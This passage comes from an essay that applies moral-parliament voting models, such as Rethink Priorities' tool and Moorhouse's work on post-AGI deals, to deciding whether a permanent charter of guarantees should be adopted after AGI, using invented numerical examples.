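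The designers also tested how much the facts matter. The Cassandra Fund would raise public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project, yet in a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it did badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When they multiplied its scale by ten, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still did not.

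Approval voting resists such changes because a delegate's approval is all or nothing. A delegate who already approves of an allocation can't approve of it more strongly, and a larger estimate of the future's value doesn't sway a delegate whose worldview counts only people alive today. The Nash bargaining result is consistent with the earlier finding that multiplying all of one delegation's scores by ten left the bargained charter unchanged. The designers changed the size of one project, which gave every worldview that cares about future people a reason to prefer the Cassandra Fund to projects it had previously ranked higher, whereas the multiplication changed only the units of one worldview.

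### Changes since 2024

In October 2025 the designers made the tool easier to adapt. Clatterbuck's *Navigating donation dilemmas* (2025) introduced four new parliaments, on bioethics, global health charities, farmed animals and the growth of effective altruism. To build another, a user saves an existing parliament as a Google Sheet, edits the features, projects and worldviews, and loads the sheet back into the tool. Each project needs a name, an ID number, a scale and shares that add up to 1 within each feature. Changing a feature means updating every project and worldview to match. Users can't add a new method of deciding through the spreadsheet, so they can't introduce a two-thirds rule this way.

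The bioethics parliament has six worldviews, including the libertarian one and a "rule of rescue" view that puts people in immediate danger first. The same six can be applied to spending on COVID-19, maternal health or global health without being rescored. With equal representation and no diminishing returns, Clatterbuck and colleagues found that approval voting divided the COVID-19 budget between vaccine research and the vaccination campaign. Only half the voters approved of this allocation, but no other had more support. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gave everything to vaccine research, because two worldviews favoured it so strongly. When Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* assumed diminishing returns, expected choiceworthiness gave vaccine projects only slightly more than half the money.

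Rethink Priorities' latest work turns the idea into products for donors. In the funding proposal *Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising*, the organisation acknowledged that its beta version might be too complex for many donors and suggested a short quiz. In May 2026 it launched such a quiz, the Donor Compass, along with a Cross-Cause Fund that divides donations among other charitable funds (Rethink Priorities, 2026). Both use a new model that builds on the Moral Parliament Tool.

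In the new model, users assign a credence to each method as well as to each worldview, and the model averages the budgets that the methods produce. It had nine methods at launch, but Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now lists six. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example that shows why users need to hedge across methods. A donor with $10 million has 20% credence in a worldview that gives great weight to future generations and 80% in one that is skeptical of the most optimistic estimates. If each worldview's share goes to its preferred fund, a biosecurity fund gets $2 million and global health gets $8 million. The biosecurity fund gets everything under expected choiceworthiness, because the first worldview's scores are around 10<sup>31</sup> and the second's are only around 10<sup>4</sup>.

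### Entering the guarantees as projects

The original five features can describe some of the guarantees. Human survival would make both good lives and suffering possible, so it needs two entries, which the tool allows. The numbers here are invented, and the risk settings assume both effects are certain.

| Feature | Good lives | Suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 100 | −40 |
| Beneficiaries | Humans 100% | Humans 25%, mammals and birds 75% |
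| Population | Alive now 5%, existing soon 5%, later 90% | Alive now 5%, existing soon 5%, later 90% |
| Effect type | Good things 100% | Bad things 100% |
| Value type | Pleasure and pain 50%, flourishing 50% | Pleasure and pain 100% |
| Risk | 100% chance of the stated scale | 100% chance of the stated scale |

A total utilitarian who gives full weight to everything scores human survival at 100 − 40 = 60. Under a suffering-focused worldview that gives no weight to good things, the score is −40. Under a human-centred worldview, which excludes the animals, only a quarter of the suffering counts, so the score is 90. A perfectionist who values only flourishing gives it 50. These scores have the same signs as the stakes points. The tool's Kantian, though, would be indifferent, because she cares only about justice and equity and neither effect involves them. The rights-based delegates gave survival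 +1.

Entering a guarantee this way makes it easy to test the factual assumptions. If the suffering were 120 instead of 40, the total utilitarian score would fall to −20, but the human-centred and perfectionist scores would stay positive. In the balanced profile, the 25 total utilitarians would join the ten suffering-focused delegates in voting against human survival. If the other four delegations still supported it, the guarantee would get 65 votes and fail.

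Other guarantees need features that the original tool lacks. The right to leave is mainly about liberty, which the bioethics version could partly cover with its feature for autonomy. Digital-mind standing requires adding digital minds as a new kind of beneficiary and assigning them a weight in every worldview. Human final authority fits worst, because its human-centred supporters want humans to make the decisions even if someone else would produce better results, and a list of who benefits can't represent that preference.

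A simpler approach is to enter the stakes points directly. Rethink Priorities' parliament for global health charities has a single feature, moral weight, with a category for each kind of benefit. A charter version could have one feature with seven categories, one for each guarantee. Each guarantee would have its whole share in its own category and a scale of 10, and each worldview's weight for a guarantee would be its stakes points divided by ten. For human survival, the weights would be 0.2 for T, −0.3 for N, 0.1 for K, 0.1 for S, 0.3 for V and 0.2 for H.

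The tool multiplies features, so a guarantee that was negative on two of them would get a positive score. Using a single feature also avoids this problem. Even then, users should check that the tool handles negative weights properly, because the bioethics parliament has a negative number for a project but none for a worldview.

### Dividing a budget and adopting a guarantee

The tool would then treat the guarantees as things to spend money on. By default, it assumes the value of funding a project rises with the square root of the amount, so four times the money does twice the good. Given the balanced profile's average scores, expected choiceworthiness would put about 43% of the budget into mental integrity, 30% into human survival, 15% into the material minimum, 8% into the right to leave, 3% into digital-mind standing, 0.8% into human final authority and 0.2% into the suffering ban. With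 diminishing returns turned off, mental integrity would get the whole budget because it has the highest average score.

These figures could help divide a budget for enforcing the charter, but they don't determine which guarantees the charter should include. All seven averages are positive, so the same rule would lead to adopting all seven whenever adopting one doesn't use up money for another. The newer model's way of hedging between methods has the same limitation, because it can average two budgets to get a third but can't average a charter of three guarantees with a charter of seven.

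The mismatch also changes how approval voting works. By default, as Rethink Priorities explains, a delegate approves of any allocation that gives her at least 80% of what she would get from her ideal one. With two projects and square-root returns, her result is:

result = (value of project 1 × √its share) + (value of project 2 × √its share)

The best result she can get is the square root of the sum of the two squared values.

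| Values of the two projects | Best possible result | Result of an even split | Percentage of best | Approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 5.10 | 4.24 | 83% | Yes |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 71% | No |

The first delegate would ideally put 96% of the money into her favourite project, but she still approves of an even split. In general, a delegate approves of an even split if she values her second project at least a seventh as much as her first. The second delegate cares about only one project and approves of a split only if that project gets at least 64% of the budget.

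In the tool, the second delegate refuses only because money spent on one project can't be spent on the other. If the two projects were guarantees, she would have no reason to refuse, because adopting the one she doesn't care about would still leave her with everything she wants from the other.

One can still apply the 80% rule to a charter by comparing the total score each delegation gives it with the total that delegation gives its ideal charter. The table does this for three charters under the balanced profile: the three guarantees that pass a sincere vote, the six that the vote trade produces, and all seven.

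| Delegation | Ideal charter | Three guarantees | Six guarantees | Seven guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (25 seats) | 6 | 4 (67%) | **5 (83%)** | 2 (33%) |
| N (10) | 7 | −2 | 4 (57%) | 4 (57%) |
| K (20) | 9 | 4 (44%) | **8 (89%)** | **8 (89%)** |
| S (15) | 10 | 7 (70%) | **9 (90%)** | **10 (100%)** |
| V (10) | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 | 2 (33%) |
| H (20) | 7 | 4 (57%) | 1 (14%) | 4 (57%) |
| Delegates who approve | | 0 | 60 | 35 |

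No delegation approves of the charter that the sincere vote produces. Each of its guarantees has at least 70 votes, but every delegation wants something the charter leaves out, and the approval threshold of 80% of an ideal charter is demanding. The most approvals any charter gets is 60. The six-guarantee charter gets that many, and so does the same charter without the suffering ban, if exactly 80% is enough for the sufficientarians.

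The result depends heavily on the threshold, which users can adjust. If the threshold were half of the ideal, the six-guarantee charter would get 70 approvals, and if it were a third, all 100 delegates would approve of the seven-guarantee charter. The tool's designers present 80% as a default, not a moral standard, so a user would need her own reason for using it to choose a permanent charter.

### Why bargains are rare in the tool

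Rethink Priorities reports that the delegates representing its worldviews seldom reach a bargain. If they don't agree, each delegate spends their own share of the budget on whatever they like best, so a bargain has to be better than that for all of them. Suppose two delegates have $100 each. They have different favourite projects, see no value in each other's, and share a second choice. Each gets 10 points from spending $100 on her favourite. If every $100 spent on the second choice gives each of them 6 points, pooling their money gives each of them 12 points instead of 10. If it gives them only 4 points, they would get 8 each by pooling and would do better apart. With constant returns, the second choice therefore has to be worth more than half as much per dollar as each delegate's favourite.

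Few projects meet that standard for worldviews as different as those in the tool. One prioritises animals, another people alive today, and another future generations, and each gives relatively little weight to the others' priorities. Pandemic prevention might appeal both to people who care about the present and to people who care about the distant future, but it would still have to compete with each group's favourite project. The designers expect more compromises among similar worldviews. In their parliament on farmed animals, where the worldviews disagreed only about moral weights and risk, the delegates agreed to move money from fish to the other animals.

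Bargains are more common over the charter than in the tool, largely because indifferent delegates can vote for what others want without giving anything up. In the tool, a delegate who supports a project spends money that could have gone to her favourite. The rarity of bargains in the tool is therefore weak evidence about how often delegates to a charter could agree.

The tool also can't represent bargains that play out over time, such as wagers and loans. In a wager, two sides agree on a division of support that will shift when they learn more. Rethink Priorities thinks wagers might be among the most common bargains in reality. The two sides might bet on a fact they disagree about, or one side might buy insurance, giving up some money now for extra help if the worst case becomes likely. Each side might also bet that its own projects will prove effective, since that is when it would gain most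 from extra money. In a loan, a worldview with an urgent project borrows from one whose projects can wait.

A charter could include wagers. Total utilitarians and human-centred delegates disagree partly about whether powerful AI systems would abuse their freedom, so each side might expect to gain from an agreement that gave humans the final say for fifty years and then removed the guarantee if the AI systems had stayed within set limits. But the guarantee would then be conditional instead of permanent, and somebody would have to judge the AI systems' conduct. Loans would be harder to arrange, since they require later decisions in which the borrower can repay the lender.

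### How well the tool represents deontologists

The original tool turns every worldview's opinion of a project into a number. Rethink Priorities concedes that this may suit deontologists badly, partly because they may order their preferences differently from consequentialists and behave differently in a parliament. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that one shouldn't treat an absolute ban on violating rights as a simple subtraction from a project's score. They consider work by Lazar and others a promising way to include such views but have not yet built it into the tool.

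The 2026 model has the same difficulty. Rethink Priorities says the model's versions of non-consequentialist theories are proxies for what those theories would recommend and don't reflect the reasoning behind the recommendations. The model doesn't yet include virtue ethics.

A proxy may be enough for a sincere vote, because only the sign of a score counts. Expected choiceworthiness also uses the score's size, so other benefits could outweigh a right that the delegates regard as absolute. Approval voting is less affected because it turns scores into a yes or no. But a delegate who objects absolutely to one guarantee might still approve a charter that included it if the rest gave her 80% of her best result. She would need a separate rule allowing her to reject any charter that required a forbidden act.

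### Choosing what to reuse

For a charter, the tool is most useful before the vote. Its features require users to specify who would benefit from a guarantee, how much, and with what risk. Users can then change one estimate and see which theories switch sides, as the total utilitarians did when the estimated suffering in the survival example rose.

Two of the tool's voting methods, ranked choice voting and the Borda count, could also compare complete charters, because they pick a single winner instead of dividing the budget. The tool's Borda count gives an option one point for every alternative a delegate ranks below it and subtracts one for every alternative ranked above it. If the balanced parliament uses this method to choose between no charter and the charters with three, six and seven guarantees, the seven-guarantee charter wins with 140 points. The one with six gets 110, the one with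 three gets 20, and no charter gets −270.

Such results need checking against other shortlists, since *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* warns that small changes in the set of projects can radically change the tool's output. Adding the charter that has every guarantee except the suffering ban and human final authority doesn't change the winner here, but it moves the six-guarantee charter from second to third.

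Winning a Borda count is also much easier than passing the two-thirds rule. In a direct contest, 45 delegates prefer the seven-guarantee charter to the one with six, 25 prefer the reverse and 30 are indifferent. Counting abstentions against a proposal, testing a vote trade and telling a trade from a threat all require a separate model. That model can be a small spreadsheet. Six rows of stakes points and a column of seats are enough to calculate every sincere vote and compare all 128 charters. The user still has to enter her own moral judgement about which deals the delegates may make and what happens if they fail to agree.

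## Whether such a vote can justify permanence

A vote can show which guarantees a parliament would choose, but not whether anyone should make them permanent. Someone who accepts the result could adopt the winning guarantees permanently, wait and keep everything open to revision, or adopt them now and set a date to review them.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a guarantee is worth 10 units if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and that a person is 70% confident it is good. Adopting it permanently is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If she waits until she knows the answer, she will adopt it only if it is good, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 if she can still adopt it then. Waiting is therefore better if she is more than 57% likely to still be able to adopt it (4 ÷ 7). She could also adopt it now and have it reviewed later, which is worth 7 − 10*e* if the reviewers decide wrongly with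 probability *e*. This is better than permanence if *e* is below 30%, which means the reviewers are less likely to be wrong than she is now.

This leaves out any harm done before the review and assumes that people can still repeal the guarantee then. Even so, much of the disagreement about permanence comes down to whether the chance to act will last and whether later people will be wiser.

### Deals that people can make only early

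Some opportunities to make agreements about the world after AGI will not last. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse, compares such agreements to insuring a house against lightning, which can benefit both owner and insurer only if they sign the contract before lightning strikes.

In Moorhouse's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so the value of an amount is its logarithm to base 10:

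value of the gamble = 0.5 × log 10,000 + 0.5 × log 1 = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

A guaranteed 100 units also has a value of 2, so each side should prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 to the gamble. An even split would give each side 5,000.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
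| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split suits both sides only while neither is more than about 92% likely to win. Moorhouse also shows that both should expect the surplus to shrink over time, whatever the current odds. The odds are as likely to improve as to worsen on average, but a move away from even odds reduces the surplus more than an equal move back increases it.

Groups negotiating a charter could be in a similar position. If nobody knows whether humans or AI systems will hold most of the power in fifty years, supporters of each might accept protections for the losing side that they would refuse once they knew their side had won. Moorhouse compares this to choosing the rules of a society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing one's own place in it. Terms agreed under uncertainty tend to improve everyone's prospects, while terms agreed after it is resolved reflect who has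 more power. The veil is only partial, because today's negotiators already know that they are human and alive.

The argument is much weaker for a single morally uncertain person. Her suffering-focused delegates might want a guarantee that would last even if she lost confidence in their theory. But if she came to think the theory was false, she would have no reason to honor the guarantee.

Moorhouse also describes deals that depend on an unanswered moral question. Ava and Ben each expect to have 50 units of resources. There is a 10% chance that something like total utilitarianism is correct, in which case Ava thinks each unit could do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. He promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, while the expected value of hers, by her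 own count, rises from 545 to about 1,040. An AI system they both trust could settle the question. They have to make the deal before then, but it needn't be permanent, since it ends when one of them hands over the promised units.

Moorhouse worries most that people will commit themselves before they are wise enough. They might later see that their reasoning was poor from the start, and not just regret the result as anyone who loses a bet may. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold the vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

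He suggests several safeguards. Parties might have to pass a test of understanding, or agree that a future AI model may void the deal if it was ill-conceived given what they could have known. Society could also cap the share of future resources that anyone may stake, perhaps at 10%. A guaranteed material minimum would be easier to cap than a guarantee of the final say over all major decisions, which commits nearly everything at once.

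A stronger party may also break its promise, as one reader objected in response to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's short version of the essay. Moorhouse is fairly unsure that a power-sharing deal could be enforced, though more hopeful than not. He favours a small set of early deals with safeguards, which is much more limited than a permanent charter.

### The long reflection

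MacAskill's warning about past utopias is a reason to wait, because today's voters have no better claim to have found the final moral truth than the designers of those utopias had. He and Toby Ord have promoted the idea of a "long reflection" before humanity makes its most important irreversible decisions. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a description from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in which civilisation would spend perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value.

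Some people now think that AI could shorten this to weeks or months. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, doubts it. AI can help people learn facts much faster, but he thinks that changing what they value takes experience and practice, which happen at the speed of a human life. If an AI system simulated someone and predicted that, after enough reflection, she would want to maximise a particular crystalline structure, hearing the prediction wouldn't by itself make her value it. Torges concludes that people could finish in months only by handing almost all the reflection to AI systems, and that the results might seem alien to those who had to live with them.

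If Torges is right, credences in moral theories may keep changing long after AGI has answered most factual questions. That weakens the case for an early permanent vote, but it also makes waiting riskier, because the chance to adopt a guarantee would have to last for generations.

Waiting also requires a lot of enforcement. In excerpts collected in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few specific disasters, such as nuclear war. A world that kept every option open might need a more powerful government than a world that adopted a short charter.

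Even MacAskill doesn't want everything to be open to revision. Forethought's list of conditions for a society that can find its own way includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures that let it deliberate. Extinction would end that deliberation, and it would not last long if a ruler altered people's minds.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once people have aligned and thoroughly tested them. These systems would sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments, so nobody would have to lock in today's values. A permanent guarantee of human final authority could prevent this handoff, unless humans could delegate the decisions and take them back.

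### The value of moral diversity

A permanent charter might stop a better moral view from ever gaining influence. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) discusses a draft paper in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society benefits when some people explore unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few may be advances.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how many different people should hold power after AGI. In its simplest model, "bodhisattvas" want to use distant galaxies in the morally best way, "rivals" want the same galaxies for something incompatible, and everyone else cares mainly about what happens nearby. The value achieved is the bodhisattvas' share of the two groups:

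share of possible value = bodhisattvas ÷ (bodhisattvas + rivals)

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a random group of 100 powerholders will probably contain neither, and the bodhisattvas' expected share is about 1%. With 10,000 powerholders it is about 43%, and with many more it approaches 50%. Adding people also raises the chance of including a "destroyer" who could ruin everything, though according to the essay it is rather unlikely that one person could do so.

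From several such models, the essay estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, assuming they differ as much as randomly chosen living people. The estimate depends heavily on guesses about how rare each type is. The models also leave out fairness and other considerations, and the essay's overall best guess is that the right number is higher.

A moral parliament of 100 delegates is much less diverse. It has no delegate for a theory with a credence well below 1%, or for one that nobody has thought of yet. That hardly matters for small decisions, but a permanent charter could exclude such a theory for good. Waiting can also reduce diversity, though, if a small group seizes power in the meantime. A right to leave and protection against mind control could help unusual views survive, so the case for diversity supports some guarantees and counts against others.

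### Freezing today's credences

The parliament's justification is that a person should act on the credences she has. By the same reasoning, she should hold a new vote when those credences change. Newberry and Ord list when to repeal policies among the questions that still need work.

A result can be unstable even when the person expects her credences to stay the same on average. In the balanced profile, the two theories that oppose the material minimum have a combined credence of 30%, so the minimum passes. Suppose the person thinks that, after ten more years of reflection, this combined credence is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. The average is still 30%, so she has no reason to change her credences today. But there is an even chance that her later parliament would reject the guarantee, with only 60 votes in favour.

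If she rejects a guarantee now, she may be able to adopt it later, but she can't repeal a permanent one. This gives her a reason to demand more than 67 votes for permanence, or at least a result that would survive any plausible change in her credences. Human survival and mental integrity do much better here than the material minimum, because their 90 votes leave more room for her credences to change.

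### When the order of the votes decides

Voting cycles are another reason to distrust a single final vote. In the cycle that Newberry and Ord describe, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the parliament votes between two of these options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins. For example, if it first chooses between A and B, A wins and then loses to C.

The same thing can happen with the charter. For example, three charters in the balanced profile all include human survival, the material minimum, mental integrity, the right to leave and digital-mind standing. The first adds the suffering ban, the second adds human final authority, and the third adds both.

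| Winner | Loser | Votes | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering ban | Human final authority | 35–30 | 35 |
| Both | Suffering ban | 45–25 | 30 |
| Human final authority | Both | 55–25 | 20 |

If the larger side wins each contest, each charter loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. In an ordinary legislature, the losers could bring their proposal back the following year. If the charter were permanent, they would have to keep whichever one the chair happened to put to the vote last.

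The two-thirds rule helps because none of the winners in the table has the 67 votes needed to replace a charter that the parliament had already adopted. The rule also makes any cycle of three options impossible. A delegate who prefers A to B and B to C can't also prefer C to A, so each delegate can support at most two of the three wins in a cycle. A hundred delegates can therefore cast at most 200 winning votes in the three contests, but three wins of 67 need 201.

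With four options, the two-thirds rule no longer prevents cycles, because the delegates can supply 300 votes and four wins need only 268. There are 128 possible charters, and only requiring unanimity would rule out every cycle among them. The two-thirds rule can also make the order of voting matter in a different way. If no rival can get 67 votes against the charter already in force, the first charter adopted stays, even if 55 delegates prefer another and only 25 prefer to keep it.

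Avoiding cycles altogether might mean letting a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes determine the outcome. Newberry and Ord regard inconsistency of this kind as almost necessary to prevent that. A person may reasonably accept such inconsistency in choices she can revisit and still be unwilling to accept it in a permanent one.

### People who have no delegates

A permanent charter would mostly govern people who don't exist yet, as well as any digital minds that people create. None of them has a seat. In one person's moral parliament this is deliberate, because the delegates represent theories, and total utilitarian delegates count future lives as much as present ones. But how well the parliament protects these groups depends on the person's credence in each theory. If she puts nearly all her credence in theories that ignore digital minds, few delegates will speak for them.

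The omission is more serious when real groups hold the seats. Digital-mind standing gets 55 votes in the balanced profile. If digital minds held 27% of the seats and all voted for it, while the other delegations shrank in proportion, it would pass with 67. However, allocating such seats would be very difficult, because anyone who could copy digital minds could create voters, and anyone who trained them could influence how they voted.

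This also makes a mistake harder to correct later. MacAskill observes in an essay for Forethought that much moral progress has come from disenfranchised people campaigning and building coalitions. Digital beings may never do this if their makers train them to endorse their situation, whatever it is like. Their lack of complaints would then be little evidence that a charter treated them fairly.

Two thirds of today's delegates can't consent on behalf of all these beings. A high threshold protects only minorities who have seats. It may even hurt those without seats, since 34 delegates can block a guarantee that would protect them.

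### What happens to rigid constitutions

Constitutions are the closest precedent for a permanent charter, but most have not lasted long. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* puts their mean lifespan since 1789 at 17 years. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half last more than 19 years, though good design can substantially reduce the risk of an early end.

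Making a constitution hard to change can shorten its life. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* finds that constitutions last longer if many groups take part in adopting them, if the text is specific and if the amendment process is flexible. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* attributes the survival of the country's 1814 constitution largely to its flexibility. *Replacing and Amending Constitutions* finds that Latin American countries are more likely to replace a constitution when politicians can't adapt it through amendments or judicial interpretation.

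The United States constitution is an obvious exception, because it has been in force since 1789 even though *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* ranks it among the hardest to change. Americans ratified 15 amendments in the first third of that time, seven in the second and five in the third. But judges have often reinterpreted it, so the rules have changed more than the text.

Some constitutions go further and forbid certain amendments altogether. *Eternity clause* counts such clauses in 59 of 193 written constitutions. *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* describes how drafters often use them after a war or a dictatorship to protect the core of a settlement, such as limits on presidential terms or a commitment to human rights. People who have just stopped fighting have good reason to want promises that the next majority can't cancel.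 But ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* warns that even a consensus in parliament with strong popular support may not be enough to change such a clause.

This evidence supports broad agreement when a charter is adopted and some flexibility afterwards, but the two-thirds rule provides only the broad agreement. The evidence may also understate the danger of rigidity, because people who couldn't amend a bad constitution have usually been able to replace it. If AI systems could enforce a charter indefinitely, people might no longer be able to replace it, and its mistakes could become permanent.

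### What a review clause gains and costs

A review clause can win votes from people who object mainly to permanence. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. Moorhouse suggests that this provision may have made the treaty possible.

Human final authority could gain votes in the same way. In the balanced profile it gets 45 votes, and the 25 total utilitarians oppose it because they fear that humans will misuse resources for ever. Suppose the guarantee lasted only thirty years and raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 85% without affecting the quality of later centuries. If that quality is 10% of the best feasible future, as in the earlier calculation, the expected value of the future would rise from 8% to 8.5%. The total utilitarians would gain half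 a percentage point instead of losing three, and their votes would bring the total to 70.

A time limit wouldn't satisfy every opponent. Followers of Nozick who regard taxation as comparable to forced labour would hardly accept it just because it was due to end in thirty years. Total utilitarians object to the suffering ban mainly because it is absolute, so they would want an exception more than a review.

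Much depends on the voting rule at the review. If the guarantee stays unless 67 delegates vote to repeal it, human final authority is quite secure. Even if the total utilitarians turned against it and persuaded all the suffering-focused and rights-based delegates, they would have only 55 votes. The total utilitarians might therefore refuse to support a temporary guarantee, since it would probably become permanent. If the guarantee lapses unless 67 delegates vote to renew it, the total utilitarians can safely agree to it, but its 45 firm supporters can't renew it on their own. A simple majority rule would leave the decision to the 30 suffering-focused and rights-based delegates, who don't currently care either way.

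People who wanted certainty lose something under any of these rules. A worker who fears becoming destitute after her job disappears may find little comfort in an income guaranteed only until the next review. Moorhouse also warns that if one side has become stronger by then, the new terms will favour it. Both sides may race for power as the date approaches, and the original agreement could collapse before the review starts. Among real groups, a deadline would give the stronger side another chance to make threats.

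The opposite danger is that a temporary arrangement never ends. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes how leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then forty more. Even a minimal set of shared norms could gradually lead to something much more rigid. Human final authority is especially vulnerable to this, because if the review counts as a major decision, humans would decide whether to keep their own authority. An independent review would need to include some people or AI systems that the guarantee didn't put in charge.

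The same essay suggests that short commitments could also lead to better decisions. Representatives of every country might spend a month drafting a constitution, realise that they need longer and adopt a temporary one for a year. They could keep extending the process as long as they found it useful, with better advice each time. This would suit guarantees that depend on unsettled facts. For example, a tribunal might learn much more about which AI systems are sentient, and people might discover whether human control makes the world safer.

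Guarantees of human survival and mental integrity have a stronger claim to permanence, because later people need both to correct anything else. Nobody can hold a review after extinction, and a review means little if a government has made the voters unable to disagree. Suffering-focused delegates would still object to guaranteeing survival. The guarantee of mental integrity has fewer opponents, but its wording may need to change because drafters can't foresee every technology that might alter a mind, so someone would need the authority to interpret the text.
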